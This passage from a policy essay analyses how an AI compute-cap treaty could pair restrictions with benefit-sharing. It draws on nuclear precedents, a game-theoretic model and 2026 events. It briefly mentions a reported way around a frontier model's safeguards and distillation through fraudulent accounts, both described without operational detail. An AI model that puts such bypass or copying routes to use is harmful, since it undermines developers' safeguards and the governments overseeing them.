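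A date is the simplest trigger. If A must share whatever models it has finished by 1 January, nobody has to decide whether a condition has been met, and A can't dispute that the date has arrived. But A would have to share those models even if they were unsafe, and wouldn't have to share a better one it finished on 2 January.

Requiring a model to pass a safety test before A shares it deals with the danger but gives A a reason to avoid a pass. Developers normally want their models to pass, but if a pass obliges A to give B something valuable, A may submit the model without its safeguards or never ask for the test. B, meanwhile, may press for an easy test. The treaty can make deliberate failure less attractive by treating a model that is too dangerous to share as too dangerous for A to release.

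An expert body could weigh evidence that a fixed test misses. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafts a ban on AI systems above 10^24 operations and lets a future agency lift the ban if there is "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and used safely. The draft doesn't define that phrase or give the agency a deadline. A state that wanted a delay could withhold data or keep asking for further studies, and a state that wanted the ban lifted quickly could nominate sympathetic experts. The agency would also do its own research on controlling powerful AI, so it might be judging its own work.

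Governments could also decide themselves when sharing is due. This option makes delay easiest, because if both must agree, A can block its own duty to share.

Delay hurts B because models become outdated quickly. If training efficiency triples every year, then after two years B could use a training run barely above the reporting line to match a model originally trained at the ceiling, and A's promise to share that model would be worth very little. A and B therefore need an automatic deadline, with a test that can hold back a dangerous model without ending the duty to share.

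### What the owner gives

The fullest survey of the options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and other institutions. It divides the options into sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table ranks five forms of sharing from least to most dangerous.

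| What A gives | How far it could spread danger | Whether A can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Little, unless B spends it on chips | A can stop future payments |
| Safety methods | Little, though some also make models more useful | No |
| Use of a model through a controlled interface | Some, because A can block dangerous requests but B can train another model on the answers | Yes, except for what B has already learned |
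| Computing power | More, because B chooses what to compute | Yes if B uses it remotely, but hardly if the chips are in B |
| Model weights | Most, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and pass it on | No |

B can spend income on anything. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A company gives up little by signing early, but it has more reason to break the promise later. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, and Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon the cap to attract more investment. Governments are not much more reliable. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

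Sharing computing power is riskier than it looks because the recipient may be able to train its own models with it. Suppose A sets aside 20,000 chips, or 1% of its fleet, for B. If the chips run only A's model, B gets only answers, but if B may run its own programs on them, it can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The treaty would then have to count those operations towards B's limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that states may find it harder to coordinate responsible use as more of them acquire large amounts of computing power. The American restrictions of November 2026 on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad suggest that Washington would be reluctant to share computing power.

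A will prefer benefits it can withdraw, but B has reason to distrust them. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 governments, warns that a few providers can restrict or cut off access and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. Dennis and colleagues make a related point about dependence. If B's hospitals planned around A's model and A then withdrew it, the hospitals could be worse off than if A had never offered it.

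Defensive tools may be a good place to start. In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis expect sharing these tools to carry fewer risks than some other forms of sharing. If the tool is a model that finds software flaws, A might send B only the repairs. This would be safer than sending the model, but B would still depend on A to decide which flaws to look for.

### Who receives it, and on what conditions

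A and B could share with each other only, with every state that accepts the treaty's limits, or with the whole world. Sharing only with members gives outsiders a reason to join. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civil nuclear technology to other countries. Countries would receive AI benefits if they committed to safe development and agreed not to pass high-risk models to non-members.

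*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the United States could use such benefits to build a coalition or protect its lead. It distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but notes that the boundary is unclear. A medical service built on A's model is mostly a benefit, but the same model gives B more power if B's army uses it to plan operations. A would want conditions on how B uses the model, and B would then have to let someone check that it was meeting them.

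Some conditions mainly serve the provider. A might require B to use only A's cloud services, or to stop developing competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could keep the recipient from building its own abilities. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits of AI spread.

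A right to buy access may also be of limited use to a poor country because of the price. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to one leading model and receiving a million back cost about $18. According to Dennis and colleagues, this was about 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. About a third of the world's population also lacked reliable internet access, so some members would need cables and electricity before they could benefit.

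### Controls first or sharing first

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and it argued with the Soviet Union about whether to give them up before or after inspections began. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect all others, and promote peaceful uses.

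The United States would make its largest concessions last. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and make sure that the Authority knew how to produce atomic energy once an adequate system of control was working. Until the treaty was ratified, it would disclose only what other countries needed to understand the proposal. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), an American study published that March, had already stressed that disclosure could come in stages. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to fix the stages or a method for moving between them, but he didn't list the stages.

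Baruch was cautious partly because sharing would shorten the warning of a violation. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but might need only 12 months if its government seized a plant the Authority had built there for peaceful purposes. He therefore wanted quick punishment, and no Security Council veto to protect a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order in a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six. *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because no inspection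 could guarantee peace. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times objected in *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) that his plan had no inspection system.

Each sequence left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs and could argue that the controls were not yet adequate. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to do so in August 1945.

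The Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow's position shifted somewhat over the next six months. In October a scientific adviser complained that Moscow seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, by contrast, describes those six months as a debate in which neither side moved at all.

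That December, the commission found that a ban was essential but could not ensure peaceful use by itself, according to a Soviet telegram published by the Wilson Center. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted. By January 1952, Moscow was proposing that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but it still wanted to limit the control body's right to interfere, according to a declassified paper published by ICAAD, a human rights group.

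A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his. The sequence would matter more to two governments that both wanted an agreement. A and B could exchange inspections and benefits in small steps, so that neither had much to lose at any step. This would work for access to a model, which A can expand gradually and cut off, but not for a single file of weights.

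### Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968, combines a restriction with a duty to share. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civil nuclear material. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges all members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to do so must also help develop peaceful uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

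Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology for peaceful uses, but it doesn't specify what triggers this duty, which goods it covers or what they should cost. The treaty also creates no body to decide whether an exporter has refused unfairly, so in practice each exporter decides what is possible. Article III allows exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under inspection, and requires that the inspections avoid hampering members' economic development.

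Exporters and importers have argued about these provisions for decades. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, which takes a view close to Washington's, argues that countries have a right to the benefits only if they obey the treaty's non-proliferation rules. It adds that suppliers have duties too, since Article I forbids the nuclear powers to help anyone else obtain a bomb. Many developing countries reply that exporters impose conditions the treaty doesn't contain. They often object to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export rules. The members are especially cautious about equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, because both processes can produce material for power stations or bombs.

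The text partly supports each side. Article IV ties the right to peaceful energy to Articles I and II, so a member that seeks a bomb can't claim it, but it doesn't mention Article III. A member that obstructs inspectors while denying any interest in a bomb can therefore still argue that it keeps the right. But Article IV doesn't entitle any member to a particular machine. The exporters weakened their own position in 2008, when the Group exempted India from one of its main rules although India had never joined the treaty. Members that had given up nuclear weapons could see a nuclear-armed state gaining access to the same trade.

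A could refuse B's orders for chips in the same way and call it a security measure. To limit such disputes, the treaty could list the permitted reasons for refusal, require a written answer within 30 days, and let someone other than the exporter review any refusal.

### Article V and peaceful explosions

Article V is closer to what A and B have in mind, because it covers a specific technology that was both promising and dangerous. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas from rock. The nuclear powers promised that other members would receive any benefits without discrimination and under international observation. They also promised to keep the price of the explosive devices as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs from it.

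Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to transfer a nuclear explosive device or control over it. If a supplier had used a device to dig a canal for another country, it would have had to keep control of the device itself. Similarly, a controlled interface lets a recipient use an AI model while the supplier keeps control of it.

The arrangement was never used. The treaty left the details to a special international agreement. Negotiations were to begin "as soon as possible", but governments never concluded one. Demand was also weak. American experiments produced radioactive gas that was hard to sell. Digging a canal with nuclear explosions would have thrown radioactive debris into the air, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty already prohibited any explosion that spread such debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. The United States ended its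 programme in 1977. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 explosions at home before stopping in 1988.

India's test of May 1974 made the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions harder to defend. India called the test peaceful, and had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, so it did not break the treaty and had no claim under Article V. But the test showed how easily a state could present a step towards a bomb as a civil project. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened controls on ordinary nuclear trade.

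The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but accepted a compromise: ten years after the treaty enters into force, a review conference may consider allowing them underground, but only by consensus and only if an amendment rules out any military benefit. The treaty is still not in force, so the ten years haven't begun. In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in the light of the test ban, so its promise remains in the text but has no practical effect.

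Article V is weak evidence against controlled access, since the technology itself disappointed. It is better evidence that a treaty shouldn't leave a sharing agreement to later talks, because suppliers have little reason to hurry once restrictions are in force. It also shows the risk of promising a particular technology. A specific AI model may be obsolete before the recipient can use it.

### Proposals for AI

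The sharing article in Miotti's treaty has the same weakness. In one sentence, states promise to work in good faith on measures to distribute the potential benefits of "safe and beneficial" AI globally. The article doesn't specify what they will share, when, or at what price. A short article may be easier to sign, and Miotti offers the draft as a template. But A could comply by attending meetings, while the cap on B's training runs would apply from the treaty's first day.

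Dennis and colleagues go into much more detail but don't draft a treaty. They recommend starting immediately with low-risk measures, such as digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, and discussing the more ambitious ones in a dedicated forum. They also raise the possibility that sharing is redundant because companies already sell AI almost everywhere. That objection is weaker for a rival state, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China or Russia in January 2025.

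*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) links benefits to non-proliferation more directly. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and combines redistributing income, transferring technology and skills, and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework is mainly meant to help developing countries, whereas B is a rival close behind A. The combination still suits A and B's treaty because it makes access and restraint parts of one arrangement.

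The hard part is deciding which technology is safe to transfer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turned ideas from a related workshop into proposals for India's AI summit in February 2026, including credits for computing power, shared patents and a commitment to models with openly available weights. It also calls for safeguards on openness. A sharing clause could accept open weights for small models with well-known abilities, but probably not for a model near the treaty's ceiling.

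Some proposals would give the task to an international institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies serve poorly. Like Baruch's Authority, it would promote peaceful uses, but it would not have a monopoly on dangerous work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled cross-border flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and suggests development funds through the United Nations and the World Bank. Such a body could eventually take over the service that A provides to B, but two states could start without it.

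### A clause for A and B

Each paragraph of this model clause settles one of the four choices.

> **1. Trigger.** When a party's training run exceeds 10^26 operations, a panel begins testing the model under the conditions in Annex 1. Each party names one member, and a third is drawn by lot from a list agreed at signature. The panel decides by two votes. Within 270 days of the run exceeding 10^26 operations, the owner lets the other party use the model. If the model has not passed testing by then, the owner keeps it inside declared facilities and offers the other party its latest model that has passed.

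Inspectors already count operations, so the starting date doesn't depend on the owner announcing it. A run of 10^27 operations on 160,000 chips would pass 10^26 after about 18 days and end after 181, which leaves 107 days for the final tests. A has less reason to fail the test deliberately, because it couldn't release the model either. It could still use a failed model for its own research, which is a gap in the clause. B might vote against a safe model to keep it off the market, so a lot depends on whether the third member is neutral.

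> **2. What the owner gives.** The owner runs the model for the other party on 20,000 chips in the neutral data centre, and supplies the methods needed to use it safely. The owner need not hand over the weights or the training code. Either party may suspend the service for 14 days if the model is causing serious harm. A longer suspension needs the panel's approval.

Joint control prevents A from cutting off B's hospitals when the two governments quarrel. The neutral data centre also keeps A from reading B's questions and B from copying the weights. No such centre exists yet, so for now A would have to host the service, and B should not send it anything secret. The paragraph doesn't name a model, so B keeps receiving newer ones as A trains and tests them.

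> **3. Recipient and conditions.** The receiving party may open the service to its own people and organisations. It pays the running costs but not the development costs. It may not give other states access to the service or train another model on its answers. Any state that accepts this treaty's limits and inspections may apply for the service on the same terms.

The price rule comes from Article V of the NPT. The ban on training with the answers is hard to enforce, because B could train a small model on a few chips that inspectors are unlikely to sample. A can reduce the risk by limiting how many answers one user gets. More members would need more chips, so A might want to cap its total contribution before it signs.

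> **4. Order.** Both parties keep tamper-proof records of their chips' work from the treaty's first day. The exchange has five steps, 14 days apart. At each step, each party opens the records of another 400,000 declared chips to random checks, and A adds 4,000 chips to the service. A starts with its best existing model that has passed the test. If one party misses a step, the other may stop at the previous one.

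B gets something useful within weeks. The records matter because without them B could finish a forbidden run on chips that inspectors could not yet check. With 42,000 chips instead of 32,000, it would need only 69 days. The schedule also assumes that engineers have installed the recording equipment before the treaty takes effect, and the installation could take much longer than the five steps. If B stopped after the second step, A would be running its model for B on 8,000 chips and could sample the records of 800,000 of B's chips.

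## Judging whether a promise to share makes restraint worthwhile

Under the model clause, B would open its chips to checks and get to use A's models. Whether this is a good exchange for B depends on how it would expect to fare in a race and whether A would keep providing access. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse this kind of bargain as a mathematical game, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent.

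### The game

Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. At some point that neither can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power and ends the race. Everything before it is basic AI. In each period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a product that terrorists can misuse, which harms both states.
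3. If a discovery goes beyond what either state knew before, it may be transformative AI.
4. If it isn't, the state that is ahead may give the other some of its knowledge. The recipient can use this without causing failures, because the leader has already tested it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| G | Number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead | 1, 2 or 3 |
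| ν | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| φ | Chance that a period of research causes a failure | Only λφ matters |
| λ | Cost of a failure to each state | λφ = 0.25 |
| α | Value per period of one unit of basic knowledge; a state that has it alone gets α, and two states that share it get α/2 each | 0.9 |
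| τ | Winner's gain per period after transformative AI | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period after transformative AI | 4 |
| δ | Value today of 1 point received next period | 0.95 |

One period of research costs 1 point, which sets the scale for the other amounts.

In the bargain, the laggard stops doing research, and the leader gives it one older unit of knowledge after each new discovery, so the gap stays at G. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the sharing ends permanently and both states race. The leader never shares its last and most valuable discovery, transformative AI, so the laggard gives up more than B would under a treaty that also caps A's training runs.

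### A case that holds and a case that fails

The bargain survives if two conditions are met. The laggard must expect at least as much from the deal as from racing G steps behind. A leader that has just made a discovery must expect at least as much from sharing it as from withholding it and then racing G + 1 steps ahead.

The laggard's side of the deal is the easier one to calculate. Let D = δ/(1 − δ), today's value of 1 point in every future period. The deal is then worth

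[ν(1 − θ)Dα/2 − νθDκ − λφ] / [1 − δ(1 − νθ)]

With the values in the table, D is 19. The laggard has a 36% chance per period of receiving a unit of knowledge worth 8.55 points, which adds 3.08 on average. It has a 4% chance of losing the race, which would lose it 76 points and so subtracts 3.04. The leader's failures subtract another 0.25 on average. The total is −0.21 per period. Dividing by 0.088, which accounts for discounting and the chance that the game ends, gives −2.4. The laggard expects to lose from the deal, but it may lose more from a race.

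The value of racing is harder to calculate because the gap keeps changing, so one has to solve for the value at every gap at once. The results below leave out the knowledge each state already has, which is worth the same to it whether or not it races.

| Gap | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | The laggard defects |
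| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | The leader defects |

This matches the pattern Stafford and Trager report for these values, in which the bargain works only at a gap of 2.

If the penalty for losing the race is 1 point per period instead of 4 (κ = 1), the deal becomes worth 23.5 points to the laggard, which accepts it at every gap. But the leader now has less to fear from being overtaken. At a gap of 1, withholding is worth 45.0 points to the leader, while sharing is still worth 43.9. Larger gaps make withholding even more attractive, so the deal fails at every gap.

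### Why the gap can be too small or too large

A laggard that is close behind has a fair chance of winning, so it won't give up the race in exchange for older knowledge. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because a deal is possible only when the gap is between these extremes. It also explains why higher stakes can, oddly, make a deal possible. When losing would do great harm, the leader will share knowledge to avoid a race even if its lead is fairly comfortable, so there start to be gaps at which both sides would accept a deal.

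The Goldilocks effect doesn't always occur. If basic AI is worth little, a distant laggard gives up without the leader sharing anything. If basic AI is worth somewhat more but failures are very harmful, the leader shares however far ahead it is, because it wants to prevent the laggard's accidents. If basic AI is worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. The effect appears between these cases when discoveries are frequent, each has a low chance of being transformative, and the stakes are high. Stafford and Trager established those conditions partly by computation, so the result is less general than a full proof would be.

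High stakes are reassuring in only some models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. In their model, states can't pay one another to stay out of the race.

### Can the dangerous technology be separated?

The most important assumption is that the laggard can give up one technology and still receive help with others. Stafford and Trager call this an essential feature of the bargain. Their equations apply it less strictly, because they place all knowledge on a single scale and have the leader share knowledge from levels it has already reached. The laggard stays away from transformative AI only because it has stopped advancing along that scale.

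Even nuclear technology only partly meets this assumption. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also found, however, that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

General-purpose AI meets this condition less well. A can separate out some narrow products, such as a tool that reads X-rays or a list of software repairs. It can't separate out a model that writes good code, because B's engineers can use the same model on a hospital's records system and on their next training run. If A shares such a model, A has to rely on safeguards and on monitoring B's use.

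Three other assumptions also favour a deal:

- Shared knowledge keeps its value for ever. AI models go out of date, so A would have to keep sending newer ones.
- Both states know the size of the gap.
- Each state has a single will. A real leader's successor, legislature or courts may stop the supply.

Stafford and Trager also relax the assumption that each state can see what the other is doing. In one version of their model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. The bargain can survive without monitoring if transformative AI is a long way off or if failures are likely or damaging. But this version assumes that secret discoveries bring the laggard no benefit until it uses them openly, and that a failure exposes the secret research. B, however, might profit for years from a model hidden in a military laboratory.

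In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This also works for some parameter values, but an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. This is a reason for A and B to tie the duty to share to declared training runs, which both can count.

### Monitored access as payment

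If A lets B use a model through a controlled interface, A keeps control of the model and can see whether B's use is growing suspiciously. B gets medical, scientific and commercial benefits without paying to develop the model. B's leaders also have something to lose if inspectors catch them cheating.

In the game, however, access of this kind is closer to a cash payment than to shared knowledge, and Stafford and Trager mention it when discussing payments. Payments can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds, because the leader continues its research while it pays and the gap grows. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, so the leader can stop paying without consequences. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side agrees to begin. The risk of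 this is greatest when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is distant. Shared knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard keeps up and can always resume the race.

A and B's treaty is less exposed to this than a simple payment would be. The ceiling of 10^27 operations also binds A, and B keeps its 2 million chips, its researchers and the right to train declared models, so B could leave and still compete. But A could pull ahead through better methods, which the treaty doesn't restrict, and that would weaken B's threat to leave.

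Sharing knowledge is itself risky because it helps the rival. The bargain keeps the gap the same, but B would be more capable in absolute terms if it later broke out of the agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so help that closed the gap could bring about the harm. If the laggard is very hostile, capable and close behind, catching up can reduce the shared risk. A would therefore have to judge how hostile and capable B is, and how far behind.

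### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the government's letter didn't detail the security concern. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

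The dispute shows that such a model fits the separability assumption poorly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 partly lacks. Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. An honest customer would make the same request. Anthropic also said that the flaws it had been shown were minor and that other companies' models could find them too.

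*Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts that customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait for further talks with the government.

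A foreign hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have had no warning and nobody outside the US government to appeal to. The stoppage was short, however, and a government may have good reasons to stop a dangerous service quickly. A and B's clause allows a 14-day suspension before a panel has to approve an extension, so a similar order would have needed the panel's vote by 26 June to continue.

### Copying through answers

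In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check them.

If it is right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. The limit on answers per user that A might impose on B would then do little unless A also knew who was behind each account. On the other hand, the copying happened even though Anthropic wasn't selling Claude in China, and a treaty service with registered users might make copying somewhat easier to notice. A should probably consider the risk of copying when choosing which model to offer.

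### Ten months of chip policy

American policy on selling chips to China changed direction within the year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse certain exports with a review of each case. It limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. By May the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. The total of up to about 750,000 chips would be enough for more than 20 of the forbidden runs in the example.

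By contrast, the rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the example's assumptions, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the US limit is far stricter than A and B's.

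WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. It also points to signs of a split within the government, since the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The rule isn't a complete ban, since Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider each licence application individually. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that American supply is possible but can't be counted on even a few months ahead.

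### The stated refusal

Trump has also said that he doesn't want to share the American lead. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

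This is how the leader reasons in the game when the gap is 3 or more. But Trump may be overestimating the lead. *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that when he made the same claim in January, experts and industry leaders put the lead at only a few months. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which matches a laggard at a gap of 1. If Washington acts as though the gap is 3 and Beijing as though it is 1, they won't reach a bargain even if the true gap is 2. Nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to one step in the game, so the comparison can't settle who is right.

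### Making the promise harder to break

A needs more inspections when B doubts its promise to share. If B fully trusts the promise, a secret run is worth 10 points to B, and A needs about 10 reliable random checks of B's chips to deter one. If B thinks A is as likely to stop supplying as to continue, the run is worth 20 points and A needs 18 checks. If B doesn't believe A at all, A needs 26 checks, the same as with no promise.

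Supplying in stages, as in the model clause, also lets B learn from each delivery whether A is reliable. The stages shouldn't have a known end, because A would have no reason to make a delivery it knew was the last. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could disclose all its research up to a certain date, or particular milestones on a schedule. Either would be easier to check than a promise to share "benefits".

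A could also deposit something valuable with a third party, which would give it to B if A stopped sharing without a permitted reason. In the game, when the bargain failed at a gap of 3, the leader gained only 0.5 points by withholding, so a deposit worth slightly more would keep it sharing. A deposit of 2.2 points, or about two periods' research spending, would be enough to keep the leader sharing at any gap. At a gap of 1, where the laggard defects, the laggard would have to deposit about 4.1 points. Real governments can't measure the gains from defecting this precisely, and someone has to decide whether a stoppage was justified.

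Money is the simplest deposit. Model weights would be worth more to B because they would let B continue if A withdrew, but a thief could copy them, and B would have a reason to provoke a breach. An older model would be safer, provided A replaced it regularly.

Joint operation addresses the problem of June more directly. If staff from both states ran the service in a third country, an order from A's government couldn't switch it off within hours, though it might still stop it later. Under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need new American authorisation if the data centre's use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If A had a similar law, it could keep legal control over a centre it had promised to share.

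A could deal with this by passing a law that gave B a licence to use the service for as long as B complied and listed the only grounds for suspending it. A later legislature could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly. A could also issue the licence before B opened its first data centre to inspectors, which would give B's leaders less reason to doubt A's promise the way Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer.

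## Handling accusations, violations and withdrawal

Suppose the treaty between A and B has been in force for a year, and a random check finds a job that is missing from B's register. The job may be a forbidden training run, or it may be missing because of a clerical mistake or a fault in the recording equipment. Such a dispute normally has five stages: noticing an anomaly, asking for an explanation, inspecting the site, reaching a finding and responding to it.

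The forbidden run in the example takes 90 days. B's engineers could then copy a one-terabyte file of weights in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A has to complete all five stages within those 90 days, minus the time it took to notice anything, while past arms control disputes have taken years.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a large interior radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American delegate raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had created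 to discuss compliance. The Commission couldn't rule on disputes. Each government judged the evidence for itself, according to Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019).

The Soviet government replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In an internal note from December 1986, held in a collection at George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. In public, the government maintained its explanation. It let three members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987, and they largely agreed that the radar would be poor at guiding interceptors. But they confirmed that its position and direction broke the rules, and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites.

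In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States wanted it dismantled without conditions, and that August its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. Gorbachev agreed to the American demand in September 1989, and his foreign minister admitted the violation a month later. Demolition began around May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported, almost seven years after the radar's discovery.

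Both governments knew where the radar was and which way it faced, so lack of evidence wasn't the main cause of the delay. Michael Krepon recounts in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Soviet leaders had chosen the site because building at a permitted one in the far north would have been extremely difficult. They had little reason to abandon the investment until Gorbachev wanted the START treaty on long-range missiles, which Washington refused to conclude while the radar stood.

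The wait did little military harm because the radar was unfinished and badly suited to missile defence, but a finished AI model would be useful to B immediately.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

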